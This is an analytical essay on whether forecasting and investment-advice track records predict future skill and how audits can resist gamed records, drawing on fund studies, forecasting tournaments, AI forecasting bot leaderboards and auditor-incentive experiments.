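The Investment Adviser Association's *Persistence Scorecard Doesn't Predict Investor Success* (2025) objects that investors need good long-term returns, which don't require beating the market every year. The association, which represents investment advisers, examined the 25 best of more than 170 large-company funds with 20-year records. Those 25 earned 11.3 percent a year, against 10.7 percent for the S&P 500, but on average they trailed the index in 9 of the 20 years. Seventeen of them never beat it five years in a row.

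A test based on streaks will usually fail a skilled adviser. An adviser who beats the baseline by an average of 2 points a year, with a standard deviation of 4 points, has valuable skill. Such an adviser beats the baseline in about 69 percent of years, but does so five years in a row only about 16 percent of the time.

However, the association chose its 25 funds after seeing all 20 years of results, and only from funds that had survived, so investors in 2005 could not have known which funds to buy. Luck could also have produced the whole advantage. If 170 funds without skill trailed the index by an average of 0.8 points a year because of fees, and their yearly results varied around that average by 4 points, the best 25 would beat the index by about 0.6 points a year.

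Comparing two whole five-year periods avoids the problem with streaks. Ganti and colleagues also made this comparison and reported that far fewer than half of the winners repeated, but they counted every fund that closed or changed style as a failure. Among large-company funds that did neither, 53 percent of the earlier top half finished in the top half again, compared with 42 percent of the earlier bottom half. For all American stock funds together, the pattern reversed, and 47 percent of the earlier top half finished in the top half, compared with 54 percent of the earlier bottom half. These results give a buyer no reliable reason to prefer the earlier winners.

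### Skill that customers never receive

Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, showed that fund returns could fail to persist even if managers' skill persisted. In their model, a manager has a limited supply of good ideas, so a fund's advantage shrinks as the fund grows. Investors add money to funds with good records until they can expect no advantage after fees.

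Suppose two managers each charge 1 percent a year, and each manager's advantage over the market shrinks by 1 percentage point for every $1 billion invested. Manager A would beat the market by 4 points with a very small fund, and manager B by 2.

| | Manager A | Manager B |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage with a very small fund | 4 points | 2 points |
| Size at which investors stop adding money | $3 billion | $1 billion |
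| Advantage at that size, before fees | 1 point | 1 point |
| Advantage for investors, after fees | 0 | 0 |
| Value added per year | $30 million | $10 million |

Manager A is much better, but investors get nothing extra from either manager. A study of their returns would find no difference to persist.

The last row is Berk and van Binsbergen's (2015) measure from *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*. They multiplied each fund's return above comparable index funds, before fees, by the money it managed. The average fund added about $3.2 million a year, and differences between funds lasted for up to ten years. By this measure, a good record does predict skill, although most of the reward goes to the manager in fees.

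The model doesn't fit all the evidence. It predicts that investors match the market after fees, but Fama and French found that funds at nearly every rank fell short after expenses. Investors seem to leave too much money with managers who don't earn their fees.

Copying would have the same effect on Halyard's portfolio advice. If a million customers buy the share it recommends each month, the price will jump before most of them can trade. An audit could correctly find that Halyard picked shares well when it had 1,000 customers, but a new customer would still gain nothing.

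### Superforecasters kept their lead

The Good Judgment Project, an academic team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament that the US government funded from 2011 to 2015. After each year it picked the most accurate 2 percent and called them superforecasters. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters* (Mellers et al., 2015) reported that the superforecasters stayed well ahead the following year. If their success had been luck, they would have fallen back toward the average.

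Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015) reports a correlation of about 0.65 between individual forecasters' results in successive years, so someone who finished 2 standard deviations above the average could expect to finish about 1.3 above it the next year. It also reports that about 70 percent of superforecasters stayed in the top 2 percent from one year to the next, compared with the 2 percent expected from luck alone.

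Part of this persistence may have come from how the project treated its winners. It put them in teams with other superforecasters, where they could share information and challenge one another. Winning the title may also have made them work harder. The 70 percent figure therefore comes from talented people in unusually good conditions, and an auditor can't assume it applies to a winner who goes back to working alone.

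The Metaculus crowd forecast, which is the median of everyone's predictions with more weight on recent ones, has an even steadier record. It has ranked in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016. The crowd's members change constantly, but taking the median keeps removing individual errors.

ForecastBench can't yet add to the evidence on human persistence because, as Good Judgment points out, its superforecasters took part only once.

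### Why markets and tournaments differ

When people act on a good forecast of a share price, they move the price and use up the forecast's advantage, whereas a good forecast of next month's riots doesn't make the following month's riots any harder to predict. Investors also have to beat other professionals with a great deal of money at stake, while the early superforecasters competed with volunteers who varied widely in effort and ability. Such wide differences in skill are easier to detect, and a tournament can include a hundred or more questions a year on which to measure them.

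Halyard's forecasts fall between the two. Its Brier score on riots or court cases could hold up for years. Its edge over a prediction market is more likely to shrink, even if its forecasts stay as accurate, because customers who trade on the forecasts will push the market price toward them. An auditor should therefore test separately whether the Brier score and the edge over the market persist.

### Do the same bots keep winning?

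Metaculus's lists of leading bots allow a rough test of persistence. Of the ten bots on its spring 2026 team, chosen for their results on 198 questions, six were also among the ten best bots on the 99 questions shared with the professionals. By luck alone, the two groups would have had fewer than one bot in common on average. Both sets of questions covered the same months, though, so the same events could have helped the same bots on both.

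Comparing results across seasons is a more demanding test. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus's top ten included seven bots from outside developers. Three of them, pgodzinai, manticAI and CumulativeBot, made the equivalent list in spring 2026, when 111 outside bots took part. Even if all seven had entered again, chance alone would have put three or more of them in the top ten only about 2 percent of the time. Some of the other bots were probably first attempts by hobbyists, though, so most of the field may not be very hard to beat.

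The order near the top is much less stable. Panshul42 won in the second quarter of 2025 but missed the top ten in spring 2026. GreeneiBot2 won that spring after coming third in late 2024, according to Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark*. The spring top ten had average scores between 13.2 and 18.9, with confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide, so Metaculus could not clearly separate any of them.

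A bot's rank can also understate its skill. FutureSearch's bot was one of the two that missed the top five in spring 2026 only because they skipped so many questions. It was first of 163 bots in the summer contest when FutureSearch (2026) described its methods, before the final results.

Changes in the questions can make forecasting skill look less persistent than it is. Early in 2025 Metaculus added numerical and multiple-choice questions to a contest that had used only yes-or-no ones, and a bot built on OpenAI's o1 took first place. When Wilson and Bash ranked the bots on the yes-or-no questions alone, the o1 bot lost its lead and the ranking looked much more like the previous season's.

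### Fixed bots and updated bots

A bot that competes under the same name in two seasons is rarely the same version. Metaculus lets outside developers change their bots even during a season. The company behind manticAI said that it improved its bot throughout early 2025, when it relied on OpenAI's o3-mini, and that it planned to switch to its own models. Consistent results across seasons are therefore evidence about the bots' developers.

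Metaculus also enters its own bots, which give a rough idea of what happens when nobody upgrades the model. The table compares two of them with twsummerbot, an outside developer's bot.

| Bot | Third quarter 2024 | Fourth quarter 2024 | First quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, GPT-4o | 4th of 55 | 17th of 44 | 44th of 45 | 82nd of 96 |
| Metaculus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13th of 55 | 42nd of 44 | 34th of 45 | 54th of 96 |
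| twsummerbot | 8th | 9th | 8th | Top ten (questions for bots only) |

The GPT-4o bot fell from near the top of the rankings to near the bottom, probably because better models entered. The bot was not entirely constant, because OpenAI adjusted the model and Metaculus changed the bot's news source and parts of its prompt. The Claude bot's rankings are much more erratic. Metaculus warns that ranks are a poor measure of progress because they depend on how many new bots enter and how many weak ones drop out.

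A fixed bot can also get worse in absolute terms as its knowledge ages. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) cites a backtest called Daily Oracle, in which models' performance fell by 21.5 percent on true-or-false questions and 11.3 percent on multiple-choice questions over four years. Access to recent news reduced the decline but did not eliminate it.

### Does a record carry over to the next model?

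Some developers add skill of their own that might survive a change of model. In early 2025, twsummerbot, which used GPT-4o throughout, averaged 5.5 points a question more than a typical entrant, while Metaculus's simple GPT-4o bot averaged 5.5 points less. Their confidence intervals did not overlap. Most of the other prize winners that Wilson and Bash compared had no such clear lead over a simple bot with the same model.

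In autumn 2025, Metaculus found that the top five outside bots beat simple bots on the same models by 5 to 11 points a question. It also estimated that new models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, a top bot that was no longer updated would lose its lead over a simple bot using the latest model in roughly 6 to 12 months. In Wilson and Bash's survey, one developer said they were quitting after nine months because a one-line request to a leading model worked better than their bot.

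Success also persists to some extent among the companies that make the models. Metaculus names the model behind its best-placed bot for five seasons, and OpenAI made all five: GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1, o3 and GPT-5.1. But a newer model doesn't always score higher. In spring 2026, with the same prompt and a high reasoning setting, GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 and the newer GPT-5.2 scored 8.6. At the standard setting, GPT-5.2 scored higher, at 6.5 against 4.6. The confidence intervals overlapped in both comparisons, so a buyer could not tell from these results whether the upgrade helped.

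The track records of prompts and search tools are even weaker guides to future skill. Metaculus compared search providers over three seasons, and a different one did best each time. It also used software to revise a prompt for GPT-4.1 by testing it against the crowd's forecasts. The new prompt beat the original in those tests, but in live forecasting that autumn it scored 2.8 points per question, while the original scored 4.7.

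### What persists on ForecastBench

A model that leads on one type of ForecastBench question may not lead on another. GPT-4.5 led the models on market questions in October 2025, but Bastani and colleagues found that o3 led on questions generated from statistics.

Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems, examined 25 rounds of ForecastBench in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026). It split each round's market questions at random into two halves and ranked the models on both. The rankings by Brier score had a reliability of 0.87, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. A round therefore measures the models' relative accuracy well, but because both halves come from the same round, the figure doesn't measure whether the rankings would hold the next year.

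Vaticinus Research also ranked the models by how much their forecasts improved a prediction that already used the market price. A buyer who can see the price for free cares most about this improvement, but the ranking was barely repeatable even within a round, with reliability falling to 0.09. On average, the models improved the log score by about 0.001 per question, with no upward trend between 2024 and 2026. Systems with their own research tools did somewhat better, but Vaticinus Research calls that result fragile.

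An auditor who covers several AI services can directly test whether skill persists. At the start of each year, the auditor shrinks each service's past results toward the group average and names the service with the best adjusted results. A year later, the auditor publishes that service's new score beside the average service's score and the market's. If Halyard's company replaces its model during the year, the test continues with the new version, because a subscriber who chose Halyard for its record would have received that version too.

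## Records built to pass the audit

Suppose Halyard recommends the same bet every year. The customer has a 1/1.1 chance, or about 91 percent, of gaining 10 percent, and otherwise loses everything. On average the customer neither gains nor loses, because 1.1 × 1/1.1 = 1. But Halyard has a 62 percent chance, (1/1.1)⁵, of winning five years in a row. A service with no skill would then give the auditor a complete live record of five straight 10 percent gains, with every price and date correct.

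### Selling insurance against rare events

Anyone who can trade options can build such a bet. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) describes a manager who sells contracts that pay out only if an unlikely event happens. Suppose a fund has $100 million and picks an event with a 1 in 11 chance, such as a sharp fall in share prices. It sells 110 contracts that each pay $1 million if the event happens. At a fair price of about $91,000 each, the contracts bring in $10 million, so the fund has the $110 million it might owe. The fund reports a 10 percent gain if the event doesn't happen and loses all its money to the buyers if it does.

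A manager can imitate any winning record in this way without knowing how the original manager earned it. If the original fund grew x₁ times as much as its benchmark in the first year, x₂ times as much in the next, and so on for T years, the imitator's chance of matching the whole record is at least:

1 ÷ (x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T)

For a 10 percent advantage every year, the chance is 38.6 percent over ten years.

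Investors gain nothing from this on average, but the manager earns fees. Hedge funds commonly charge 2 percent of assets a year plus 20 percent of any gains above a benchmark. Foster and Young calculated that an unskilled manager who starts with $100 million and imitates a 10 percent advantage can expect more than $40 million in fees over ten years. They examined four rules that might prevent such imitation by managers who care only about their average earnings.

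| Rule | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Pay a bonus only when the fund reaches a new high | The fund reaches a new high every year until it collapses |
| Pay the bonus only after ten years | The bonus is $43 million if the fund survives, or about $17 million on average |
| Make the manager invest in the fund | The bet is fair, so the manager's own stake loses nothing on average |
| Charge the manager a penalty for losses | The manager must set money aside for the penalty, and a skilled manager could earn more by investing it; a penalty that deters the unskilled also deters the skilled |

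(Foster and Young give $43 million as the average bonus, but it is the payment if the fund survives.)

*Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers by their returns alone. Investors also need to see what the managers hold.

The manager need not intend to deceive anyone. A developer who tunes Halyard for the best return over five calm years could produce an adviser that sells crash insurance, and may sincerely believe it has skill.

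*Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) describes Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that boasted in 1998 of the highest Sharpe ratio in its industry. Its manager told the Art Institute of Chicago that the fund could guarantee 1 to 2 percent a month in flat or rising markets, and would lose money only if certain shares fell by more than 30 percent. The fund had apparently sold options that paid out in a crash. The museum lost nearly $43 million.

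### Why the Sharpe ratio rewards it

Five identical gains of 10 percent have no volatility, so their Sharpe ratio is infinite. Adding some random variation would make the record look more natural, and the ratio would still be very high.

The Sharpe ratio also penalizes unusually large gains, because they raise volatility. Goetzmann and colleagues imagined an analyst who always knows which half of the companies in each industry will do better over the next year. Buying the better half and betting against the rest would have earned about 64 percent a year in a typical industry between 1981 and 1999, and would never have lost money. Yet the ratio across all industries would have been only 4.26, because the size of the gains varied. A manager without skill can therefore raise the ratio by selling both the chance of very high returns and insurance against very low ones.

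A manager can also move everything into cash after a lucky first few months, which keeps the gain and cuts the volatility for the rest of the year.

### The manipulation-proof measure

In *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007), the same group of economists designed a score that an uninformed manager cannot expect to raise by such methods. Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, gives the formula:

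Score = 1/((1 − ρ) × Δt) × ln[(1/T) × Σ ((1 + rₜ)/(1 + fₜ))^(1 − ρ)]

Here rₜ is the portfolio's return in period t, fₜ is the return on a safe asset, T is the number of periods and Δt is the length of each period in years. ρ, usually between 2 and 4, measures how much the investor dislikes risk. The score is the yearly return above the safe rate that a riskless investment would need to be as attractive as the portfolio.

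Suppose a portfolio gains 10 percent a year for nine years and loses 50 percent in the tenth, while cash earns nothing. Its average return is 4 percent and its Sharpe ratio is 0.22, so it beats cash by either measure. With ρ = 3, its score is −6.7 percent, meaning a fairly cautious investor would have preferred cash.

The formula gives a large loss much more weight than an equal gain, so borrowing to take more risk doesn't automatically raise the score. It also scores each period separately, so a manager cannot protect an early gain by moving into cash.

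However, the measure includes only losses that have happened. Ten straight gains of 10 percent score 9.5 percent, even if the manager could have lost everything in one bad day.

The score also depends on accurately reported prices. Under its formula, a manager can improve the score by smoothing returns, which means reporting a loss gradually over several periods, although Rácz writes that this is impossible. A gain of 20 percent followed by a loss of 10 percent scores 1.8 percent, while two reported gains of 5 percent score 4.9 percent. An auditor can prevent this by pricing every recommendation independently, as Hulbert does.

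Suspiciously smooth records are fairly easy to find. The "doubt ratio" estimates how much an investor would have to dislike risk to choose the reported returns:

Doubt ratio ≈ 2 × average excess return ÷ variance + 1

A share index that beats cash by 0.6 percent a month, with a monthly volatility of 4.8 percent, has a doubt ratio of about 6. A fund that beats cash by 1 percent a month, with a monthly volatility of 1 percent, has a ratio of 201. Rácz reports that an earlier study of 1,710 hedge funds found 34 with ratios above 150, and that other statistical methods also flagged about 80 percent of those 34. A high ratio is only a reason to investigate, since a few funds may really be that good.

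### A test that allows for unseen losses

*A Markov Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2011) describes a hypothetical "Piggyback Fund" that holds the S&P 500 index and adds 2 percent every six months by risking bankruptcy on an options bet. The fund has no skill, but a standard test gave it a t-statistic of 17, where economists usually treat 2 as significant.

Their own test subtracts the safe return, adjusts for the fund's exposure to the market and compounds what remains. As in the betting test for forecasts, the auditor can reject luck at the 5 percent level only if $1 has grown to $20. The Piggyback Fund had a p-value of 0.14 on this test, which is not significant.

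The test is slow, since a fund that beats its baseline by 10 percent every year needs more than 31 years to grow twentyfold. Recalculating the record as if the fund had also invested borrowed money can strengthen the evidence, because steady gains then compound faster. For Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway, from late 1976 to 2010, this lowered the p-value from 0.013 to 0.00095. But if Berkshire was the best of 500 shares, correcting for that selection raises the p-value to 0.475.

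The auditor must also fix the end date. Foster and colleagues simulated a fund that borrowed to double its exposure to the stock market from 1926 to mid-1968, then made an equally large bet against the market until 2010. The two bets cancel out over the full period, so the fund appears to have no market exposure, and adjusting for exposure removes nothing from its returns. At its peak in 1968, the fund had grown 226-fold without any skill. The betting test for forecasts avoids this problem because it makes no adjustment based on later data.

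### Looking at the positions

An auditor who can see Halyard's recommended portfolio can assess how it would perform in a crash before one happens. Suppose Halyard tells a client with $100,000 in cash to sell options that insure $500,000 of shares against any fall of more than 10 percent in the next month. The client receives $1,000, a gain of 1 percent, and keeps it in most months. The auditor can calculate how much the client would owe if the shares fell by more than 10 percent.

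| Fall in share prices | Index fund | Halyard's client |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | +1% |
| 10% | −10% | +1% |
| 20% | −20% | −49% |
| 30% | −30% | −99% |

These stress scenarios reveal the risk on the day of the advice. They work less well if the company knows them in advance, because it could then sell insurance against an event the auditor doesn't test, such as a currency collapse. In an earlier version of their paper, Foster and Young warn that it is extremely hard to design a risk measure that nobody can evade with options. The auditor should keep the full list of positions, choose some scenarios after receiving the advice, and look inside any fund that Halyard recommends.

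### Calibration without knowledge

Forecasts are calibrated when their probabilities match how often events happen. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing can achieve this in the long run, whatever the outcomes, so calibration alone isn't strong evidence of skill.

Pomatto, in *Calibration and Approachability*, gives a simple version in which a weather forecaster can say only 25 or 75 percent. To be roughly calibrated, it should rain on no more than half of the 25 percent days and at least half of the 75 percent days. The forecaster tracks two errors:

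e = (share of 25 percent days with rain − ½) × fraction of all days with that forecast

d = (½ − share of 75 percent days with rain) × fraction of all days with that forecast

If d is zero or negative, the next forecast is 75 percent. If e is zero or negative, it is 25 percent. If both are positive, the forecaster says 25 percent with probability d ÷ (d + e) and 75 percent otherwise.

Suppose e is 0.02 and d is 0.01. The forecaster says 25 percent with probability 1/3 and 75 percent with probability 2/3. If it rains, a forecast of 25 percent increases e, while a forecast of 75 percent reduces d. Weighted by the size of each error, the two effects cancel on average, because 1/3 × 0.02 = 2/3 × 0.01. On a dry day, both effects reverse and cancel again. No pattern of weather can keep pushing the errors up, so they shrink toward zero over time.

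The random choice is essential. If the forecasts were predictable, an opponent who controlled the weather could make it rain after every forecast of 25 percent and keep it dry after every forecast of 75 percent.

Hart (2018) reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* that, with finer forecasts, N³ periods are enough to guarantee a calibration error of at most 1/N. For Halyard's 2,500 forecasts, that maximum would be about 8 percentage points. But the method requires knowing each outcome before making the next forecast, and Halyard usually has many questions open at once.

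As *Calibeating* notes, the result casts doubt on calibration as a test of expertise. It does not undermine the Brier score. If half of all events happen, a forecaster who always says 50 percent is calibrated and scores 0.25. A forecaster who correctly sorts the events into 10 percent and 90 percent groups is also calibrated, but gets a better score of 0.09.

### Sandroni's theorem

Other pass-or-fail tests have the same weakness. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that an uninformed forecaster can pass any test that meets these conditions:

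- The test reaches a verdict in finite time.
- It has a high chance, such as 95 percent, of passing a forecaster who states the true probabilities, whatever they are.
- It judges one forecaster alone.
- The forecaster knows the test and can choose forecasts at random.

Such a forecaster can get as close as it likes to the same 95 percent chance of passing, no matter what happens.

The proof uses a game between the forecaster and an opponent who sets the true probabilities. If the opponent had to reveal them first, the forecaster could repeat them and pass 95 percent of the time. The opponent would gain nothing by choosing the probabilities at random and revealing only the odds of each choice. If a coin toss decides whether the chance of rain tomorrow is 20 or 60 percent, the forecaster can give the overall chance, 40 percent.

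Under the minimax theorem, a player who can randomize is at no disadvantage going first in a game like this. So the forecaster has a random strategy that works almost as well without seeing the opponent's choice. The finite deadline helps to satisfy the theorem's technical conditions. The proof doesn't show how to find the strategy, and computing it could be impractical.

Pomatto (2019), in *Testable Forecasts*, gives an example of a strategy that anyone could use to pass a test. A forecaster must assign a probability to every possible sequence of rainy and dry days over ten days. It passes if it gave the actual sequence a higher probability than a benchmark that treats all 1,024 sequences as equally likely. The forecaster picks one sequence at random, assigns it zero probability, and assigns each of the others 1/1,023 instead of 1/1,024. It passes unless the sequence it picked occurs, so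 its chance of passing is 99.9 percent.

An auditor who reported the log score instead of a pass would see an advantage of only 0.001 over the whole ten days. If the excluded sequence occurred, the score would be negative infinity.

### Rivals and restricted theories

Comparing two forecasters avoids Sandroni's result. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) showed that a simple test can identify which of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, to any desired precision and within a fixed time. An ignorant forecaster can't pass just by avoiding obvious errors, because its rival is stating the true probabilities. If their forecasts are almost the same, the test may not separate them, but a customer would lose little by choosing either.

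The result assumes one forecaster is informed. If neither is, one can still outperform the other. Halyard's auditor should therefore include a strong rival, such as a liquid prediction market or a panel of superforecasters, and compare their log scores on the same questions.

The auditor can also limit what forecasters may claim. Suppose everyone agrees that a machine fails with the same unknown probability each day. Pomatto's test compares the forecaster with an imaginary observer who starts with no strong view of that probability. If the forecaster says 30 percent and the machine fails on 30 of 100 days, the forecaster passes, because that exact sequence was about nine times as likely under its forecast as under the observer's. If the machine fails on 60 days, the forecaster fails badly. The forecaster can choose only the daily probability, so it cannot use the trick of excluding one sequence.

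This approach works only for some sets of theories. Pomatto shows that the observer's averaged forecast must differ clearly from every forecast the rules allow. For theories whose details take time to learn, *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) requires the expert to name a date by which it will be able to make sharp predictions. Few people would agree on such restrictions for elections or wars, so an auditor of general forecasts will usually have to rely on rivals.

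*A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) presents a test that works without either change, but tests of this kind may never reach a final verdict. For example, a forecaster might have to say how many white swans in a row would make a later black one very unlikely. The forecaster fails if a black swan appears after that point, but the test continues for as long as every swan is white.

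### When only first place pays

Proper scoring rules reward honesty if the forecaster wants the best expected score. A contest that pays only the winner changes that goal. Suppose Halyard and a rival both know that an event has a 70 percent chance, and the better Brier score on that single question wins a prize. The rival honestly says 70 percent.

| Halyard's forecast | Expected Brier score | Chance of winning |
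|---|---|---|
| 69% | 0.2101 | 30% |
| 70% | 0.2100 | 50%, by splitting ties |
| 71% | 0.2101 | 70% |

Halyard does best by exaggerating slightly, since it then wins whenever the event happens. But the rival can respond with 72 percent, and so on until both say 100 percent. Neither wants to lower its forecast, because a forecast of 99 percent wins only if the event doesn't happen. Their expected Brier scores have risen from 0.21 to 0.30, and readers can no longer learn the true probability from the forecasts.

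Extreme forecasts can also help a weak entrant beat a strong one. Suppose a contest has three unrelated questions. Each event has either an 80 or a 20 percent chance, and the rival knows which, while Halyard knows nothing. If Halyard honestly forecasts 50 percent each time, it wins only when the less likely outcome occurs at least twice, which happens 10 percent of the time. If it instead guesses 0 or 100 percent at random, it wins 16 percent of the time, although its expected Brier score worsens from 0.25 to 0.50.

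More independent questions make wild guessing less likely to win, but they don't make honesty the best strategy in a close contest. An organizer can restore honesty by paying each forecaster in proportion to its score, so that a small improvement always earns a small reward. If there can be only one prize, the organizer can draw the winner by lottery. With two forecasters:

Halyard's chance = ½ + ½ × (rival's Brier score − Halyard's Brier score)

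In the 70 percent example, against an honest rival, Halyard has a 50 percent chance of winning if it is also honest and a 45.5 percent chance if it says 100 percent. The drawback is that skill has little effect on who wins. A forecaster with a Brier score of 0.15 would beat one with 0.20 only 52.5 percent of the time.

Removing the cash prize may not be enough, because first place is also valuable in advertising. The auditor can reduce that value by publishing confidence intervals and giving the same rank to systems it cannot tell apart.

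### Which tactics have appeared in AI contests

The table matches each tactic with a countermeasure and the public evidence.

| Tactic | Countermeasure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding rare, large losses | Full positions and stress scenarios | Documented in hedge funds, but apparently not in AI contests |
| Using random forecasts to look calibrated | A proper score summed over every question, with a strong rival | Theoretical |
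| Exaggerating to finish first | Payment in proportion to the score | A known incentive, but no clear AI case |
| Choosing favorable questions | Questions the provider cannot choose, with a penalty for skipping | AI bots have skipped questions, but the motive is unclear |
| Copying the market price | Comparison with the latest price | Documented on ForecastBench |
| Entering many variants | One public list for each owner | Documented on Arena, which does not test forecasting |

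Evidence of intent is rare because outsiders see only the forecasts. The bot that gained from its extreme forecast about Nvidia had used a wrong figure, but a deliberate gamble would have produced the same entry in the record.

A company that chooses its own questions can inflate its record even when the scoring rule and baseline are sound. Halyard could look for markets with few traders, where prices react slowly to news. If the price is still 60 percent after an announcement has made the event almost certain, Halyard can forecast 95 percent and beat the market's squared error by 0.16 − 0.0025, or about 0.16. The advantage on that question would be real, but a hundred such questions would be little evidence of how well Halyard forecasts anything else. The auditor should draw questions at random from a large pool after the company has fixed the version of the system being audited, and count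 every one.

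## Who audits, who pays and what they may see

A company that hires its own auditor can also replace one that reports bad scores. Suppose three firms offer to audit Halyard for $50,000 a year, and one of them tends to resolve ambiguous outcomes in the client's favor. Halyard's company has a reason to hire that firm, and the other two then have a reason to become more lenient. This can weaken the audit even if nobody falsifies a score, because people can honestly disagree about ambiguous outcomes.

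### How Hulbert's customers changed

From 1980, readers paid for Mark Hulbert's newsletter ratings. According to the Los Angeles Times article *If You Want His Advice* (1998), a yearly subscription to the ratings cost $135, and Hulbert spent about $20,000 a year on anonymous subscriptions to the newsletters he tracked. He covered 160 of the roughly 500 newsletters on sale. Most of the others had no model portfolio, or gave advice too unclear for him to build one from.

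A newsletter could not get onto Hulbert's list by paying or get off it by ceasing to pay. A publisher he ranked last sued him for libel, and Hulbert won in 1985. Raters still face such suits. Straight Arrow News' *Judge tosses libel case against media watchdog NewsGuard over bad rating* reports that a federal judge dismissed a $13 million claim by Consortium News against NewsGuard, which rates news sites. Even a failed suit is expensive to defend against, so an auditor who publishes unfavorable results needs legal insurance or a reserve.

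Since January 2016, the newsletters themselves have paid Hulbert Financial Digest to track them. They all pay the same fee, so Hulbert can't earn more from one newsletter by flattering it. But a publisher that dislikes its ranking can now stop paying instead of suing.

Tracking only the newsletters that pay can distort the list even if Hulbert calculates every return correctly. Suppose 40 of 100 newsletters beat the market, and 30 of those 40 pay to be tracked but only 15 of the other 60 do. Two thirds of the newsletters on the list would then have beaten the market, compared with 40% of all 100.

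| | Beat the market | Trailed the market | Share that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All newsletters | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Newsletters that pay | 30 | 15 | 67% |

Hulbert's published figures don't show such a large effect. In *Letter Grades*, Eckman compared the newsletters with the S&P 500 at the end of 2019, almost four years after the change. The index had beaten 81 percent of them over ten years and 91 percent over five. In 1998 Hulbert had said that about 80 percent of newsletters would trail an index over time. Many poor performers evidently stayed on the list. However, the 2010s were unusually good years for the S&P 500, which could hide some selection, and the list can't show how newsletters that declined to pay would have done.

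The change also affects which kinds of product are listed. Hulbert Ratings' *Performance over the trailing 3 years through 7-31-2026* (2026) includes a newsletter that has not appeared since 2021. Its publisher no longer sells subscriptions, so no ordinary subscriber receives the advice, and Hulbert records the trades from emails that the editor sends him. The trades are still live, and Hulbert discloses the arrangement in a note.

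Newsletter publishers value a good rating mainly for their advertising. One newsletter, Mutual Fund Investing, claimed that Hulbert rated it number one, but the small print restricted the claim to the 25 best-known newsletters. Hulbert told the Los Angeles Times that many publishers misrepresented his rankings. An auditor's contract with Halyard's company should therefore require any advertisement that quotes a rank to give the number of services ranked and link to the full table.

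### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that payment affects what auditors report comes from factories. Since 1996 highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the plant chooses and pays. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator. They assigned about half of 473 plants at random to a new system for two years and left the others under the old one. The new system worked as follows:

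1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor about $900, whatever the audit found.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

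Under the old system, plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, although measuring a typical textile plant's pollution properly cost about $800. Some auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported.

Toward the end of the experiment, the engineers repeated readings under both systems. The table shows how many readings of soot and dust from boilers fell between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit.

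| Readings just under the limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings at the same plants | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, the auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the soot limit, while the engineers found that 59 percent did. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80 percent.

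Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system, so the improvement did not come only from choosing more honest firms.

The new system also reduced pollution, which was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Part of the difference came from a few extremely high readings at plants outside the new system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 percent of readings, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

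The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomized its timing. They argue that the parts depend on one another, because a lenient auditor would still attract more clients without random assignment, and a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report if there were no repeat visits.

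AI services could adopt a similar system by paying equal shares into a fund that assigns auditors at random. A second auditor would send Halyard a random fifth of the same questions on the same day. If the first auditor had altered ten answers, the second auditor's sample would have an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of including at least one of them. One mismatch would be weak evidence of tampering, since Halyard can give different answers to the same question, but a consistent gap in Halyard's favor would be suspicious.

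Such a scheme also needs someone to enforce it. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* says that Gujarat's regulator approved the changes under study and had members on the study team. The regulator could require plants to accept an auditor they had not chosen. Halyard's company faces no such requirement, so its largest customers would have to write one into their contracts.

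### Credit ratings and GIPS verification

A company that issues bonds usually pays the agency that rates them. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of companies rated by both an agency paid by issuers and an agency paid by investors. The gap between the two ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. A conflict of interest would produce this pattern, though other differences between the companies could contribute to it.

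In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement that required issuers to pay for ratings upfront. That makes it harder for an issuer to withhold the fee when it dislikes a rating, but the issuer can still choose a different agency next time.

Charging the users of an audit avoids this conflict but makes the audit hard to fund. Once a few customers have the results, others can get them for free, so too few may be willing to pay. An auditor can protect its income by keeping the results private, but then fewer people benefit from them.

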